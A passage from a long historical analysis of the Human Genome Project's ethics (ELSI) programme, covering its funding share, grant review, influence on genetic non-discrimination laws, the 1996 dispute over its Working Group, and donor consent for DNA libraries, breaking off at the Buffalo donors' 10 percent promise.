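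DOE is a slightly harder test because its genome budget grew by only 5 percent in FY1999 and no law required it to spend anything on ethics. Its share still stayed at 2.9 percent, which suggests that a public promise, backed by the possibility of awkward questions in Congress, could be enough to maintain the share without a statute. But the promise was cheap to keep, since abolishing the ethics programme would have freed only $2.6 million that year, less than 3 percent of DOE's genome budget.

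If Congress had cut the budget, new ethics research would have suffered most, because most grants last several years and much of each year's money is already committed. In FY2001, NHGRI spent $15.0 million on ethics, of which only $5.7 million went to new awards. If Congress had cut the extramural budget by a fifth that year and the ethics share had stayed at exactly 5 percent, ethics would have lost $3.0 million. If NHGRI had then honoured its existing grants in full, the money for new ones would have fallen by more than half, from $5.7 million to about $2.6 million.

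DOE's genome budget was roughly flat for several years, at $87.5 million in FY2000 and $86.4 million in FY2001 according to the department's *Biological and Environmental Research*. It then fell from $90.1 million in FY2002 to $64.2 million in FY2003, as the project was ending. Three percent of those last two budgets would be $2.7 million and $1.9 million, so DOE could have kept its promise and still cut its ethics programme by more than a quarter.

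## How the money was spent and what it changed

Most of NHGRI's ethics money went to research grants, which most often resulted in academic articles. Some of the work also led to medical guidance and helped shape laws, but this took three to thirteen years, and other people were also pushing for those laws.

### From application to publication

Each year Congress voted NHGRI's budget, the institute set aside the ethics share, and researchers competed for it. Most applied under a standing announcement that covered all the programme's topics and had three deadlines a year. By 2000 NHGRI had also made three special calls for research on subjects it considered urgent: testing for cystic fibrosis in 1991, testing for inherited cancer risk in 1994, and human genetic variation in 1999.

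In its 2000 review, the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group described how each application was then assessed. NIH's Center for Scientific Review checked that it was complete, and the ELSI staff checked that it was relevant. A panel of experts chosen by NIH's review officials then scored it. The ELSI staff could attend the panel's meetings but not take part. NHGRI's advisory council considered whether the panel had been fair and could recommend raising or lowering the application's priority. The director of NHGRI made the final decision. During the race with Celera, Collins therefore also decided on every NHGRI ethics grant, although he had to consider the council's advice.

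DOE's process was simpler. One official ran its ELSI programme alongside two other programmes, sent each application to three experts or assembled a panel, and decided the awards with a more senior colleague. This was more flexible than NHGRI's system, but it depended heavily on one person's time.

Researchers with NHGRI grants reported to the institute every year and filed a final report within a year of finishing. After that, neither agency had a reliable way to find out what came of the work, even though researchers often publish findings after their funding ends. Federal rules also limited how much information officials could ask for. The group therefore had to judge the programme largely from examples and citation counts, which reveal successes more readily than failures.

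### What the grants favoured

By the end of FY1999, NHGRI had funded more than 190 projects and DOE more than 95. The table sorts them by subject and includes conferences.

| Subject | NHGRI projects | DOE projects |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and fair use of genetic information | 48 | 25 |
| Genetic testing and counselling in medicine | 75 | a few |
| Ethics of genetic research | 25 | 24 |
| Education and reference works | 42 | 46 |

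NHGRI's interest in medicine came partly from the special calls on cystic fibrosis and cancer, which produced a large number of grants. The application form also contributed, because it required a detailed budget and research plan, which suited teams planning to recruit patients or run surveys. A philosopher or legal scholar working alone might need only a modest sum but had to fill in the same form. The group suspected that this put some scholars off and tempted others to pad their proposals.

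NIH put together a new panel for each round of ELSI research applications, so reviewers had little chance to agree on what good work looked like. This may have contributed to the low scores. The group found too little work by economists, anthropologists, moral philosophers and scholars of religion, and few purely theoretical studies.

Some important questions got little attention as a result. One of the group's examples was whether it is fair to protect people with a genetic risk of illness more than people at risk because they were born poor. Any law against genetic discrimination raises this question. The group also found that researchers had largely overlooked how commercial interests affect genome research, although by then the public project had been racing a company for almost two years. One exception was Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor whom DOE had funded to study patents and the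 ownership of genetic data.

The education projects reached large audiences. One sent free teaching materials to more than 30,000 biology teachers, and another trained more than 1,200 judges in basic genetics. But none had properly tested whether its audience had learned anything.

The group recommended small grants with a short application form and a permanent review panel. NHGRI introduced small grants, and by 2008 ELSI applications were scoring about as well as applications for its other research. The mix of disciplines had not improved much, and the ELSI Assessment Panel reported a widespread belief that lawyers and philosophers should look for money elsewhere. About half of ELSI applications were successful, compared with a third in NHGRI's other programmes, yet the number of applications was falling. Setting aside a fixed share of money for a field doesn't guarantee that enough people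 will send in good proposals.

### Results before, during and after the race

The next table gives the dates of five results that reviewers or participants have credited at least partly to the programme.

| ELSI work | Later result | Years between | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance task force, 1991 | genetic clause in federal insurance law, 1996 | 5 | before the race |
| Call for cancer studies, 1994 | guidance for doctors, 1997 | 3 | before the race |
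| Study of genetic testing, 1990 | federal advisory committee, 1998 | 8 | during the race |
| Call for cystic fibrosis studies, 1991 | screening guidelines, due in 2000 | 9 | during the race |
| Insurance workshop, 1995 | federal law against genetic discrimination, 2008 | 13 | long after |

Both results from the race years came from work that began long before Celera existed, so we can't use them to judge whether competition weakened the programme. Any damage would have appeared years later.

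Through a 1991 call, NHGRI funded a group of studies on how to offer people a test for the cystic fibrosis gene. An independent panel considered the studies' data at an NIH conference in April 1997 and made recommendations. NHGRI then worked on guidelines with the professional bodies for obstetricians and medical geneticists, whose members would offer the test.

The work on genetic testing in general had a less tangible result. In 1990 the ELSI programme commissioned a study from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. The institute reported in November 1993, according to Human Genome News' *IOM Issues Report on Genetic Testing* (1993). The ELSI Working Group followed up with a Task Force on Genetic Testing, which issued recommendations in 1997 on making tests safe and effective. The recommendations helped persuade the government to create an advisory committee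 on genetic testing in June 1998, which published its own report in 2000.

The many reports may have been useful because they encouraged caution. Ellen Wright Clayton, a paediatrician and law professor, observed in *Through the Lens of the Sequence* (2001) that almost every time researchers found a new disease gene, someone called for mass screening, and doctors usually asked for more evidence first. Clayton thought that fear of discrimination and the history of eugenics had also made people careful, so the caution wasn't due to the task force alone.

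### Guidance on inherited cancer

The link between ELSI money and a practical result is clearest for inherited cancer. NHGRI made its 1994 call for proposals because it expected researchers to find several genes that raise the risk of breast, ovarian and colon cancer. It wanted to know how doctors should explain tests for these genes and what they should do for people who tested positive. Fifteen teams won grants and met every year as the Cancer Genetics Studies Consortium, and five more joined later. In 1997 consortium members published recommendations in the medical journal *JAMA* on obtaining consent for the tests and follow-up care for people at high risk.

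Each step up to publication is well documented because every step took place within the programme. The paper on breast cancer risk had 142 citations by early 2000, more than any other ELSI publication that the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group discussed. The group thought that without the consortium this guidance would almost certainly not have existed, or would have been less carefully thought out. Less careful guidance seems more likely than none, since doctors would have needed some advice once the tests were available.

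The guidance's effect on patients is less clear. Citations show that other researchers read the paper, but not that doctors followed it or that it helped patients live longer. Another NHGRI-funded study found that doctors still had gaps in their knowledge of genetics, and that family doctors tended to tell patients what to do about genetic tests instead of explaining the options.

### The insurance task force and the 1996 law

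In May 1991 the Working Group set up a task force on genetic information and insurance. Its members included geneticists, lawyers, ethicists, and representatives of disability groups and the insurance industry (*Insurance Task Force Makes Recommendations*, Human Genome News, 1993). The task force delivered its report in May 1993, while the Clinton administration was preparing to reform American health care.

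The main recommendation of *Genetic Information and Health Insurance* (1993), a report by a task force of the NIH-DOE ELSI Working Group, was basic health care for everyone, whether or not they had a job. Insurers would not be able to use any information about a person's past, present or future health to refuse cover or set its price. The task force doubted that a law protecting only genetic information would work, because medical records do not keep genetic information separate and most diseases have both genetic and other causes. It suggested that insurers consider a moratorium on using genetic tests until everyone had cover.

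The recommendations went to the White House task force on health reform, led by Hillary Clinton, and into the administration's 1993 bill. In July 1994 Juengst, who was about to leave NIH, reported that the leading health bill in Congress, sponsored by Senator Ted Kennedy, now included genetic testing and counselling in its guaranteed benefits. The bill would also have stopped insurers from treating a genetic predisposition as a pre-existing condition, a health problem that someone already has when they apply for cover. "Who says we can't make a difference?" wrote Juengst (1994) in *News from the NCHGR-NIH ELSI Program*. Neither bill became law.

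Part of the idea survived in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which had Kennedy as a chief sponsor. HIPAA bars group health plans from discriminating on the basis of genetic information and from treating it as a pre-existing condition unless a doctor has diagnosed the related illness. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), it was the first federal law to deal specifically with genetic discrimination in insurance.

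The evidence linking the task force to the 1994 bill is strong because Juengst reported the link at the time, though he was not a neutral observer. The evidence linking that bill to HIPAA is weaker. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* presents the bill as leading to HIPAA but gives no evidence from anyone who drafted the clause. Still, the connection is likely, because the wording is similar and Kennedy had a part in both bills.

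HIPAA still gave the task force only a small part of what it wanted. It gave weak protection to people who bought their own insurance, and it let insurers raise the price for a whole group. Congress came closer in 2010, when the Affordable Care Act stopped insurers from refusing people because of any pre-existing condition, genetic or not. That was seventeen years after the task force reported, and the law was part of a much wider argument about health care.

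The Working Group also had some success with employment discrimination. Its members and the ELSI staff worked with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against it. In March 1995 the commission announced that the Americans with Disabilities Act protected healthy people with a genetic predisposition to disease. This guidance was a direct result of their work, but it was not legally binding.

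### The draft Genetic Privacy Act

DOE paid George Annas, a health law professor at Boston University, to write a model law on genetic privacy, which he published in 1995. Congress never passed it. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group said the model law had directly affected state legislation, but did not name a state law based on it.

States had started passing such laws before Annas published his draft. Wisconsin was the first to restrict health insurers' use of genetic information, in 1991, and Counterbalance, a website on science and religion, lists eight states with similar laws by about 1993. By 2008 more than 40 states restricted insurers and more than 30 restricted employers. Annas may well have helped, since legislators like to have a text to start from. But public worry about genetic testing was growing anyway, and without comparing the state laws with his draft, it is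 hard to know how much of the increase came from DOE's grant.

Some of the state laws were also weak in the way the insurance task force had predicted. Florida and Arkansas protected only the results of genetic tests, but as Clayton pointed out, an insurer can learn almost as much from knowing that several of a woman's relatives had breast or ovarian cancer at an early age.

### The 2008 Act

In July 1995 the Working Group and a breast cancer coalition held a one-day workshop on health insurance. Health reform had failed by then, and they recommended the kind of special protection for genetic information that the task force had doubted would work. According to the NIH-DOE ELSI Working Group's *Workshop on Genetic Discrimination and Health Insurance* (1995), insurers should not ask for genetic information, use it to refuse or limit cover or to set prices, or pass it on without written permission.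 Collins and others published the recommendations in *Science* that October.

Louise Slaughter, a Democratic member of the House, read the article and in December introduced a bill that included all four recommendations. Slaughter (2013), in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act*, recalls that the article aroused her interest. This is unusually good evidence that ELSI work influenced a legislator. But other members of Congress introduced similar bills in 1996, so there might well have been a bill even without the workshop.

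Slaughter's bill took more than twelve years to pass. By the middle of 1998 she had more than 200 supporters in the House but could not get the 218 signatures needed to force a vote. In 1999 she added protection against discrimination by employers. President Clinton banned genetic discrimination against federal employees in February 2000, at the height of the race with Celera, and President Bush backed a wider law in June 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress turned to homeland security. The Senate passed a version by 95 to 0 in 2003 and another by 98 to 0 in 2005, but both times the House bill died in committee.

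The main opponents were employers' groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce, which argued that existing laws were enough and that a new one would bring employers needless lawsuits and paperwork. Others said a law was premature because genetic discrimination was rare. ELSI researchers should have been able to settle this, but they had never properly measured how often such discrimination happened. The best-known study, which Paul Billings and colleagues published in 1992 with DOE funding, was criticized for its methods.

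Slaughter cites a 1996 survey in which 13 percent of respondents believed that they or a relative had lost or been refused a job because of a genetic condition. The survey was part of an NHGRI-funded project, so ELSI money helped produce some of her evidence. But the survey recorded people's beliefs and covered a select group, so it doesn't show how common discrimination was in the country as a whole.

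Slaughter had plenty of other help. More than 500 organisations supported the bill, including biotechnology companies that needed people to be willing to take genetic tests. There had also been alarming cases of secret testing. A railway company had tested workers for a predisposition to carpal tunnel syndrome, a wrist problem. Employees of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, one of DOE's own, had won a court decision in 1998 over tests for syphilis, pregnancy and the sickle cell gene. In the *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2008), Congress cited the Berkeley case, forced sterilisation and the sickle cell screening programmes of the 1970s among its reasons for acting, but did not mention ELSI research.

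The decisive change was probably the 2006 election, which gave the Democrats control of both chambers. Slaughter claimed that Republican committee chairs had been the obstacle, and although she is a partisan witness, the dates support her. She reintroduced the bill in January 2007, and the House passed it on 25 April by 420 to 3. Tom Coburn, a Republican senator and doctor, then blocked it in the Senate. American Medical News (2008) reported that one of his concerns was that people could sue a company twice over the same incident, first as their employer and then as their health insurer. He dropped his opposition after negotiating changes. The Senate passed the bill by 95 to 0 in April 2008, the House accepted the changes by 414 to 1, and Bush signed it on 21 May, five years after the genome project ended.

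The Act stops health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set prices, and stops employers from using it to hire, fire or promote. It has large gaps:

- It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Supporters agreed to leave these out because people who knew they were at high risk might buy more cover, which could threaten insurers' finances.
- It does not apply to employers with fewer than fifteen workers.
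- It does not cover the armed forces, veterans' health care or the Indian Health Service. Slaughter says she did not realise this when the bill passed.
- It protects people who have a genetic risk, but not those whose disease a doctor has already diagnosed.

Nobody knows how much discrimination the Act has prevented because, as Slaughter concedes, there were no systematic figures from before it passed. The Act was also meant to make people less afraid of taking genetic tests or joining research studies. This fear was real, since in one survey about a quarter of cancer genetics specialists said they would use a false name if they took a genetic test themselves. But in 2011 only 16 percent of Americans knew the Act existed, so it could not have reassured the rest.

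### Were academic articles enough?

*We have never been ELSI researchers* quotes one of the programme's original goals, which was to identify the major issues and "develop policy options to address them". A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme mainly supported academic research instead. By the end of FY1999 the two agencies had spent about $76 million, and the work they funded had produced roughly 625 articles, books, broadcasts and other products, or about $120,000 for each. That figure is crude, because the list of products was incomplete and included everything from newsletters to television series, but it explains why critics wanted more effect on policy.

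Much of the programme's influence on law came from outside the grants, which the critics could also have pointed out. The insurance task force and the 1995 workshop were Working Group activities. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* reports that the two agencies paid for the group's activities from their administrative budgets, not from the money reserved for ELSI grants. The cancer guidance came from grants, but NHGRI had chosen the problem and asked for studies of it. Annas's draft law is the main example of work from a single grant that may have changed legislation.

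The grants still helped the task force. At least four of its fifteen members, including Billings, also did research with ELSI money. Without the programme, the government would have had fewer experts to ask.

The programme's main defence is roughly that research on social effects had to exist before anyone could base policy on it. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* argues that before 1990 there was virtually no literature on the social effects of a new technology, apart from some narrow technology assessments and sociological studies. Research can also take a long time to become useful. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that companies could not patent naturally occurring DNA, part of the evidence came from a federal advisory report that drew on ELSI research.

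Supporters also credit the programme with changing how scientists think. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group thought that researchers, who once had to explain why ethical questions deserved study, now had to explain why they did not. Clayton agreed, and rejected the charge that the money had bought off the project's critics, though she admitted that "it is hard to bite down hard on the hand that feeds you". Both had reason to think well of the programme, since the agencies had appointed the group and Clayton had taken part in ELSI work. But other NIH institutes and federal agencies began funding similar research, which suggests that attitudes had changed.

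In the programme's first few years, many grants paid for conferences and broad discussion papers, which is understandable given the lack of earlier literature. But that lack hardly excuses the programme for still not having established by 2000 how often genetic discrimination happened, when this had been one of its priorities since it began ten years earlier.

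## Who advised the programme and what authority they had

Much of the programme's influence on law came from the ELSI Working Group. The group could only advise officials, who could overrule it, and it had no power over sequencing. By 1997 it no longer existed, although NHGRI was spending more on ethics than ever.

### Seven consultants

NIH's advisory committee on the genome project set up the Working Group in 1989 to plan the ethics programme. The group's seven members between them knew about genetics, law and ethics. Only the chair, Nancy Wexler, also sat on the parent committee. According to Hanna, the other six were technically consultants who served at the pleasure of the genome centre's director.

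Federal rules treat working groups as temporary. Juengst points out that under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on outside advisers to the government, the ELSI group did not exist between meetings, so each meeting was legally the work of a new group. The project's other working groups had all finished by 1996, but the ELSI group had extended its own existence in 1990, when Watson urged it to become "proactive" and develop policy.

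NIH's publications promised that the ELSI programme would develop policies on the confidentiality of test results, the quality of genetic tests and the qualifications of the people who gave them. That was a lot to ask of seven part-time advisers, and one of them, the bioethicist Thomas Murray, warned in 1992 that the public should not expect so much. In a passage that Hanna quotes, he wrote that experts like himself "lack the moral and political authority to decide what ought to be done".

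The group's membership was also narrow. It worked on insurance and employment, but none of its original members represented insurers, employers or people with disabilities. Disability and genetic disease organisations repeatedly asked for seats. The group responded by inviting as many outsiders to each meeting as it had members. Its meetings were open to the public, but nobody advertised them.

Despite these limits, the group could influence an agency that was willing to listen. In September 1990 it held a workshop on testing for the cystic fibrosis gene and then asked its parent committee to support trial studies. NIH called for proposals the following April. But Hanna thought the studies came too late to affect the policy debate. By early 1993, about a year after the studies began, the test had become much cheaper and more accurate, and much of the argument about using it had died down.

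The group had less success when an agency disagreed. In 1991 it asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for three changes to the rules that would put the Americans with Disabilities Act into effect, but the commission adopted none of them. The commission accepted the group's view on genetic predisposition only in 1995, after three years of negotiation that also involved ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department.

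The Working Group used task forces to involve people who were not represented among its own members. Two of its members led the task force on insurance, and the group later made task forces its standard way of developing policy. They were more representative than the Working Group but had no more power. Several other agencies would have to act on the recommendations of the task force on genetic testing, but it was, as the 1996 NIH/DOE evaluation complained, "a subcommittee of a subcommittee" of an advisory council at a single NIH centre.

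All four of the group's priorities concerned what happened to genetic information after scientists produced it. Some genome scientists thought even this was too ambitious. Juengst quotes one who said that if the group wanted to reform health care, it should "let Hillary [Clinton] pay for it". The scientist wanted more genome researchers in the group so that it would concentrate on problems in their own work.

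### The case for a commission

In October 1991, Representative Bob Wise asked NIH director Bernadine Healy how a good idea for a law would get from an ELSI study to Congress. Healy replied that the studies were independent and that anyone could read them. When Wise pressed her, she said that a proposal for a law would go to the health department's leaders for debate and then, if appropriate, to the White House. As far as she knew, this had never happened.

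In April 1992, the House Committee on Government Operations reported that neither NIH nor DOE had a clear timetable or set of priorities for ELSI, and that there was "no existing policy process that will use the results of the ELSI research". It recommended a law to create an advisory commission, funded by diverting part of ELSI's fixed share from research grants, but Congress did not create one.

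Juengst thought the committee was unfair. He wrote that it had ignored the Working Group's current projects, and that most people who said ELSI had no route to policy were campaigning for a new federal body. He argued that the programme used whatever route suited the problem, including personal contact. Wexler, for example, briefed Hillary Clinton on the insurance report between courses at an awards dinner. This was probably more effective than sending the report through the health department, but it depended on Wexler meeting the right person. The House committee was right that no official had a duty to respond.

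Hanna argued more fully in 1995 that the programme supported academic research well, but that funding research was a poor way to set a policy agenda because only people able to write a grant application could take part. She added that academics "can be dangerously naive when it comes to public policy". She contrasted the programme with an earlier presidential commission on bioethics, which had held open hearings and published readable reports. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* interprets her as arguing that a federally chartered commission, one with a formal and lasting legal status, would have been better than the ELSI model.

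She was a little more cautious, warning that chartering the existing group would create a commission inside the genome project, which might look like "the fox guarding the chicken coop", though she thought good leadership and a wider membership might solve this. She also credited the programme with doing things a commission could not, such as paying for teaching materials.

Commissions had a mixed record. In 1974 Congress created one to protect the subjects of medical research, and required the health secretary to carry out its recommendations or explain why not. But a later bioethics committee, which answered to members of Congress, closed without publishing a report because those members could not agree about abortion. Juengst used failures like this to argue for an "un-commission", a network of independently funded researchers who would keep watching the field while commissions came and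 went. He had a good point about continuity, but such a network could not require the health secretary to respond to its recommendations.

Collins at first sided with the critics. In December 1993 he told the Working Group that it should become more of a policymaking body. He paid for two professional staff from the budget for his own new laboratories rather than from the ELSI grants. He also added clinicians, lay representatives and genome scientists to the group. Juengst, who left NIH the following year, thought these changes were a mistake because they encouraged people to expect the group to do the work of a commission, though it lacked the powers of one.

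### The dispute of 1996

Wexler's term ended in 1995, and the group elected Lori Andrews to replace her. Early in 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes influence behaviour. Andrews resigned in February. She said that Collins's centre was interfering in the group's spending and positions. She also accused Collins of having "begun to stack" the group by giving a vote to a genome scientist whom the other members had neither nominated nor elected.

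Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing its opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". He was right about the group's legal status, which its critics had been complaining about since 1992. Troy Duster, who became temporary chair, called for the group to be independent of the genome centre and for far more money for work on social consequences.

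On 30 April Collins and Ari Patrinos, his counterpart at DOE, appointed a committee of eleven outsiders to evaluate the group. The law professor Mark Rothstein and the geneticist Anne Spence led it. Andrews suspected its real purpose was to investigate her resignation. The committee's written instructions were to concentrate on the programme's future needs and not to assume the current structure was the best.

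The committee reported in December. According to NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*, the Working Group's job was so broad that it confused even the people involved, and the group had given less advice on research grants than it might have. The committee noted "serious concerns" about the group's lack of resources and independence, its conflicts with the genome centre's own policy staff, and the centre's failure to share essential information. It did not decide whether the staff had kept information from the group, saying it didn't need to.

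The committee thought that ELSI research should stay inside the genome project, where researchers would be close to the science. But it saw no reason for agencies whose job was to map and sequence DNA to lead on policy about health insurance or discrimination at work. It therefore recommended dividing the Working Group's duties among three bodies:

- a small committee to review ELSI grants and plan future research for NHGRI and DOE;
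- a process for coordinating work on ethics across all the NIH institutes;
- a chartered committee on genetics and public policy in the office of the health secretary.

The remaining members of the Working Group resigned after the evaluation, expecting the new structure to replace them. In February 1997 NHGRI's advisory council endorsed all three recommendations. NHGRI's *The ELSI Working Group* describes the successor, the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group, as responsible for advising on the two grant programmes and helping to plan them. Unlike the Working Group, it did not have the job of proposing policy.

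The table lists the bodies that took over parts of the Working Group's role.

| Body | Years | Reported to | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group | 1997–2000 | NHGRI and DOE | reviewing grants and planning research |
| ELSI Research Advisors | 2000–2012 | NHGRI's advisory council | advice on grants and on ELSI's role after sequencing |
| Genomics and Society Working Group | from 2012 | NHGRI's advisory council | research priorities |
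| Trans-NIH ELSI Coordinating Committee | from 1997 | NIH | sharing information between institutes |
| Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetic Testing | 1998–2002 | health secretary | policy on genetic tests |
| Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society | 2002–2011 | health secretary | policy on genetics more widely |

The race with Celera came too late to cause any of this. Andrews resigned more than two years before Venter announced his company, and the Working Group had ended about a year before that announcement. When the race began, the main outside group advising on ELSI dealt only with research grants. NHGRI's advisory council could still raise ethical concerns, since a third of its members were lay people, most of them chosen for their knowledge of ELSI. But the council also had to oversee the rest of the genome programme.

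The fixed share did not protect the Working Group. NHGRI's ethics spending kept rising as the group fell apart, and stayed close to 5 percent of the genome project's budget. The 1993 Act protected money for research proposals, and NHGRI could spend that money without an independent advisory group.

### Did Collins silence a critic?

*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* gives two readings of these events and leaves readers to choose. One is that Collins and Patrinos ordered the evaluation to get rid of a group that was setting its own agenda. The other is that the evaluation moved policy work to bodies better placed to do it.

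Collins blocked a project, the chair resigned in protest, and within three months Collins had helped appoint the committee whose report ended the group. *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, by two former directors in the programme, calls the committee's evaluation part of "a routine five-year planning process". The agencies were indeed preparing a new five-year plan, but the timing makes it hard to accept that this was the whole reason for the evaluation.

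The handling of the policy work is also suspicious. In a 2003 paper, the ELSI Research Advisors proposed that researchers should "develop a body of knowledge" and that NHGRI's policy office, which was part of the director's own office, should explain it to policymakers. The Working Group had clashed with the centre's policy staff in the 1990s, and the proposal would let the director's staff decide how to present ELSI findings to the government.

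On the other hand, the case for moving policy work out of the genome project predated the quarrel. The House committee had wanted a separate commission in 1992, and Hanna had described the same weaknesses a year before Andrews resigned. Collins had also spent his own laboratories' money on strengthening the group, which suggests he had not always wanted to be rid of it. The evaluators were not obviously there to protect him, since they recorded the complaints about his staff. One of them, the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, had used ELSI money to study how the genome project set its priorities.

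The evaluators' advice was probably sound, but the government was slow to act on their recommendation for a stronger body. NHGRI had its new grants committee within a few months, but the health secretary did not set up an advisory committee until June 1998, about eighteen months after the report, and its main subject was genetic testing. A committee with a remit close to the Working Group's came only in 2002, when the sequencing was nearly finished. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* adds that few of the new bodies were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

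We don't know what was going to be in the anthology or why Collins objected to it. He may have vetoed it because it was a poor use of a small budget, which would be ordinary management, or because it might embarrass the genome project, which would be much closer to what Andrews alleged. Whatever his reasons, he had the power to stop the book, and the group could appeal only to the officials and councils it advised.

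### Were the funded critics bought?

Critics of the ELSI programme also suspected that its money had made bioethicists less willing to criticise the genome project. Researchers might go easy on the project out of gratitude or because they wanted another grant. They might also criticise the uses of genetics instead of the project itself.

Clayton replied in 2001 that most funded researchers had worked in good faith to describe the harms that genetics could do, if only as a first step towards limiting them. She added that genetics still had many fierce opponents, such as the activist Jeremy Rifkin and the campaigners against genetically modified food. If the aim had been to silence dissent, she wrote, the programme would have been "a spectacular failure". But these examples are weak, because the work by Rifkin that she cites dates from 1984, before the programme existed, and most campaigners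 against modified crops had no reason to want an ELSI grant. They show that the money did not silence everyone, but not that it had no effect on the people who received it.

Juengst had better examples, because the critics he cited were grantees. Hilgartner first studied the genome project's effects on small laboratories, then wrote about the politics of the project and of ELSI. Dorothy Nelkin, another sociologist, criticised the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar used the project as his main case in a study of the limits of explaining disease through genes. After one meeting to review ELSI proposals, a geneticist said that this was the only federal science programme he had seen that "feeds the dogs that bite it", meaning that it funded its own critics.

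Juengst gave most of the credit to the way NIH awards grants, which he thought kept researchers about as free from government influence as anyone with public funding could be. He conceded that NIH had once cancelled a grant for an ELSI conference on genetics and crime after reviewers had approved it. NIH reinstated the grant after a national controversy, which he took as a sign of how well the system usually worked. The cancellation also shows that NIH was willing to step in when a subject became politically awkward. Both this conference and the anthology that Collins vetoed were about genes and behaviour.

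His best example is the Human Genome Diversity Project, a separate proposal to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. At a planning workshop in March 1993, William Schneider, a historian with an ELSI grant, correctly predicted that it would provoke a hostile political reaction in the developing world. NIH and DOE both declined to support the proposal until its backers had better relations with the people they wanted to study. ELSI research did help to hold up a genetics project in this case, but it was an outside proposal that neither agency had committed to, so it was much easier to refuse than their own sequencing programme would have been.

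There is stronger evidence that the money influenced what people studied. The programme would not fund studies of whether the genome project was worth its cost, and Hanna found only one grant that dealt directly with the project's effect on science, $100,000 in 1992 for a study of links between universities and industry. Hilgartner's work suggests that this count is too low. But the 2000 review of the programme found a lack of studies on the broader social implications of genetics, and *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* suggests that NHGRI's focus on medical uses may partly explain the gap. Juengst relied on broad historical and philosophical studies of the project as proof of the programme's independence, but he also reported that under Collins, ELSI staff had to defend these studies at increasing length before they were funded, even after reviewers had approved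 them.

Juengst sensibly suggested looking for consistent differences of opinion between researchers with ELSI money and those without. A simple comparison would not be enough, because people who distrusted the project were less likely to apply. The Council for Responsible Genetics, for instance, refused to ask for money. A better test would compare applicants who just succeeded with those who just missed out, since the two groups should have been similar beforehand. Readers who did not know who had received a grant could then judge how critical each person's later work was. If the successful applicants became milder, that would be good evidence that the money had changed their views. NIH's files could also show whether grantees who criticised the genome project found it harder to renew their grants than equally productive colleagues who did not. Neither Juengst nor Clayton offers evidence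 of this kind.

Even a careful comparison of applicants would miss the programme's effect on which questions researchers proposed, because everyone who applied had already chosen one they thought NIH might fund. To find out which questions the programme left out, someone would have to compare its grants with the genetics research that private foundations funded in the same years, and look at the proposals that ELSI staff rejected as irrelevant before expert review.

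## Donor consent and data access during the race

The 1993 Act protected money for ethics research but not the people whose DNA the Human Genome Project was sequencing. They depended on separate consent and privacy rules, which held up less well than the budget during the race. The project took about three-quarters of its draft sequence from one man, who had signed a form saying he should expect to supply no more than 10 percent. An ethics board allowed this in October 1998, five months after Venter announced his company. The project's rule on releasing data quickly held up better.

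### The 1996 guidance

Sequencing laboratories worked from clone libraries, which are collections of fragments of one person's DNA kept inside bacteria. The bacteria copy the fragments as they multiply, so several laboratories can work on identical copies.

In the spring of 1996, project members learned that laboratories had built several DNA libraries without a consent process or approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that oversees an institution's research on human subjects. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), an investigation based on interviews and more than 100 documents from NHGRI's archive, reports that the DNA in one library seems to have come from a dead 19-year-old. Relatives had donated the body for research but had not specifically agreed to its use in the genome project. Collins was also unhappy that a donor to a library at the California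 Institute of Technology (Caltech) knew his DNA was in it.

Collins and Patrinos responded with joint guidance, approved on 17 August 1996. The U.S. Department of Energy's *NCHGR-DOE Guidance on Human Subjects Issues in Large-Scale DNA Sequencing* explains why donors needed protection. They would gain nothing personally, and their DNA would go into public databases, where it might reveal a risk of disease. Learning of such a risk could distress them, and insurers or employers could use it against them. Removing names would not fully solve the problem, because every person's DNA is unique and anyone with a second sample from a donor could match it to the published sequence.

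Under the guidance, laboratories were to keep donors' identities secret from the scientists and keep donors from learning whether their own DNA had been sequenced. One suggested method was to take samples from five to ten volunteers and pick one at random. Laboratories should not recruit their own staff, who might feel pressure to donate. They had to tell donors that nobody could withdraw a sequence once it was public and that there might be unforeseen risks. The first complete human sequence was also to be a "mosaic" of DNA from several people, so that outsiders would have less reason to identify any of them.

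Under these rules, a laboratory could not start building a new library until an IRB had approved the project, and the funding agency had to approve the consent form before anyone recruited donors. The rule about the mosaic was looser. The guidance warned that risks would increase if the sequence came from very few people, and it said there was "no scientific reason" to take all of it from one, but it did not limit how much could come from any one donor.

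The mosaic also protected the project. According to Undark, Melvin Simon, who ran the Caltech cloning work, argued in a June 1996 email that donors might keep property rights in their DNA regardless of what they had signed. A mosaic would make such rights very hard to claim.

### The promise to the Buffalo donors

Pieter de Jong, a cloning expert at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York, agreed to build at least five new libraries under these rules. On 23 March 1997 he advertised in the *Buffalo News* for 20 volunteers. Ten men and ten women gave blood after meeting a genetic counsellor, who numbered the samples and kept no record of which belonged to whom. De Jong picked one man's sample and one woman's at random. The donors' names appeared only on the consent forms, which the institute kept in sealed envelopes.

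According to the form, the team expected "no more than 10% of the eventual DNA sequence" to come from any one volunteer. De Jong chose that figure because he understood that the project would combine ten new libraries.

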